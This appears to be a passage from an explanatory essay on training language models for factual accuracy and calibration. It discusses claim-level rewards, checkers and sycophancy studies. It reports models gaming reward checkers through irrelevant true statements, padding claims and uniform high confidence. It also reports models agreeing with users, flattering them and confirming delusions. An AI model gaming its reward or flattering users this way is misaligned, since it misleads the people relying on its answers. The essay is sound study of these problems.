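$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - 0.6).$$

A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty for guessing to each claim instead of each question. The model can then leave out claims below any confidence threshold the developer chooses, and show its confidence in those it keeps.

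The table shows the share of claims that were true on two tests, and the calibration error on one of them. Each row adds a training stage to the one above.

| Stage | True claims, LongFact | True claims, biographies | ECE, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% | 0.124 |
| Imitation of corrected examples | 85.1% | 51.5% | 0.361 |
| Training for format and relevance | 83.7% | 49.2% | 0.438 |
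| Calibration | 89.8% | 64.7% | 0.195 |
| Factual accuracy | 90.2% | 65.9% | 0.189 |

These gains in accuracy are large, but the final reward for factual accuracy contributed little to them. The calibration stage added 15 points on biographies, although its training pairs differed only in how they expressed confidence. This is probably because a model that recognises its doubtful claims can leave them out. On a test that lists the facts a good answer should include, the trained model covered about as many as the original, so it wasn't simply saying less.

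Calibration improved on a third test, FactBench, but on biographies it ended up worse than before training. A user of the final model would see more true claims, but less trustworthy confidence figures on biographies.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, as Damani and colleagues had done. The model learned to give every claim high confidence. The Brier score doesn't favour this in theory, but the incentive to avoid it can be weak. If 85% of claims are true, giving them all 100% confidence instead of 85% lowers the reward by only about 0.02 per claim, while replacing one false claim with a true one adds a whole point. Each list also contains different claims, which account for most of the differences in reward. The combined reward works for short answers, but some evidence suggests that it fails for long ones.

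### What a checker misses

All these methods need something to check claims against. Liu and Wang required claims to be objective and independently verifiable, which is reasonable for a biography but impossible for much of what people ask about their families or careers. A checker that examines claims one at a time also can't detect a misleading omission, so it would have passed the assistant that recommended a vacuum cleaner without mentioning that its filter type was unknown.

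A model can also learn to exploit a checker. Liu and Wang added a relevance test because the model could otherwise earn reward with true statements that didn't answer the question. They added the penalty of 0.6 per claim to stop it from earning more just by making more claims. They anticipated these two loopholes, but developers are bound to miss some.

Giving the check more weight doesn't solve this. In the muscle example, the base model gives the false answer 30% of the time, raters prefer it 60 to 40, and training at $\beta = 5$ raises its share to 76%. Suppose the developer adds a check with so much weight that no answer survives if it fails. The check passes 95% of true answers but also 45% of false ones. The false answers that pass have the same bonus as the true ones and keep their advantage with raters, so the false answer still ends up with a share of

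$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.45 \times 1.5^5}{0.3 \times 0.45 \times 1.5^5 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 61\%.$$

If the check passes 5% of false answers, the share of false answers falls to 15%. The check must catch about seven in eight false answers to bring the share below the original 30%. A weak checker can therefore slow the harm done by biased ratings without stopping it. Real training may do worse than calculated, because the model can learn to write false answers that pass the check.

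### Will people accept the more truthful model?

None of the calibration experiments above asked people to rate the answers. The best human measurement of the trade-off is still Liang and colleagues' shopping study, in which participants' immediate ratings of the more truthful assistant and the misleading one were almost equal. However, those participants had no personal attachment to a false answer.

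People do have such an attachment when they describe their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' study of affirming advice, since published in *Science*, includes three experiments with 2,405 participants, according to El Dia's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario*. Stanford (2026) confirms that participants preferred the agreeable AI. Cheng and colleagues warned in their preprint that this preference gives developers an incentive to train for sycophancy. A developer who rewarded frankness in such conversations should expect to lose some approval. The study doesn't show how much approval a more accurate model would lose on questions of fact.

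### Has sycophancy fallen as accuracy improved?

A Stanford comparison of older and newer models suggests that better factual accuracy doesn't also cure sycophancy. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the newest models hardly ever invent references to nonexistent papers. Nearly half of the known weaknesses that the researchers examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Invented references are easy to check automatically and annoy users who look them up, while undeserved agreement is hard to check and often pleases users. The result fits the view that developers have fixed what they can measure, though the comparison can't show which change in training was responsible.

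БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a German report from November 2026, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the laboratories that measure sycophancy. It also says that in Google's own tests, the newest Gemini model scores below the level the company considers well balanced. Google reported this result itself, on a scale it chose, so the score can't be used to rank Gemini against its competitors.

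The same report describes an independent test for which researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions. In each, a person describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. In one, the user tells their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's impulsive spending, and asks whether it isn't natural that the parents now trust them more. Alibaba's Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out warning signs. The chatbots objected in about nine cases out of ten, but some agreed with users in morally grey cases, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid conflict. The models were at least a year old, and each conversation consisted of a single question and answer.

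Researchers are also trying to reduce sycophancy. *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026) reports that a team managed to curb chatbots' flattery, such as calling any question excellent. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduces psychosis-bench, a test for a more dangerous form of sycophancy. In each of its 16 scripted 12-turn conversations, a user's delusion gradually develops, and a language model scores whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps with harmful plans or suggests getting help. A better score would matter for vulnerable users, but it wouldn't show that a model had become more accurate on ordinary questions or that users liked it as much.

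One approach adjusts the model's internal activity. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in October 2026. Four researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without much affecting the others. If this separation holds in larger commercial models, a developer could reduce sycophantic agreement while largely preserving justified agreement, which could answer the main objection to penalising agreement. The developer would still need examples of users who are right and users who are wrong to find the two representations of agreement, so the method reduces the need for fact-checking but doesn't remove it.

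Users can also change how they ask. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Ask Don't Tell* that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. El Dia reports a similar finding from a 2026 conference paper, *When Truth Is Overridden*, in which claims beginning "I believe" drew more agreement than the same claims attributed to someone else. Asking "Does muscle turn into fat?" is therefore safer than saying that you think it does. This is easy to do, but people are least likely to ask an open question when they feel sure of the answer, which is when they most need correction.
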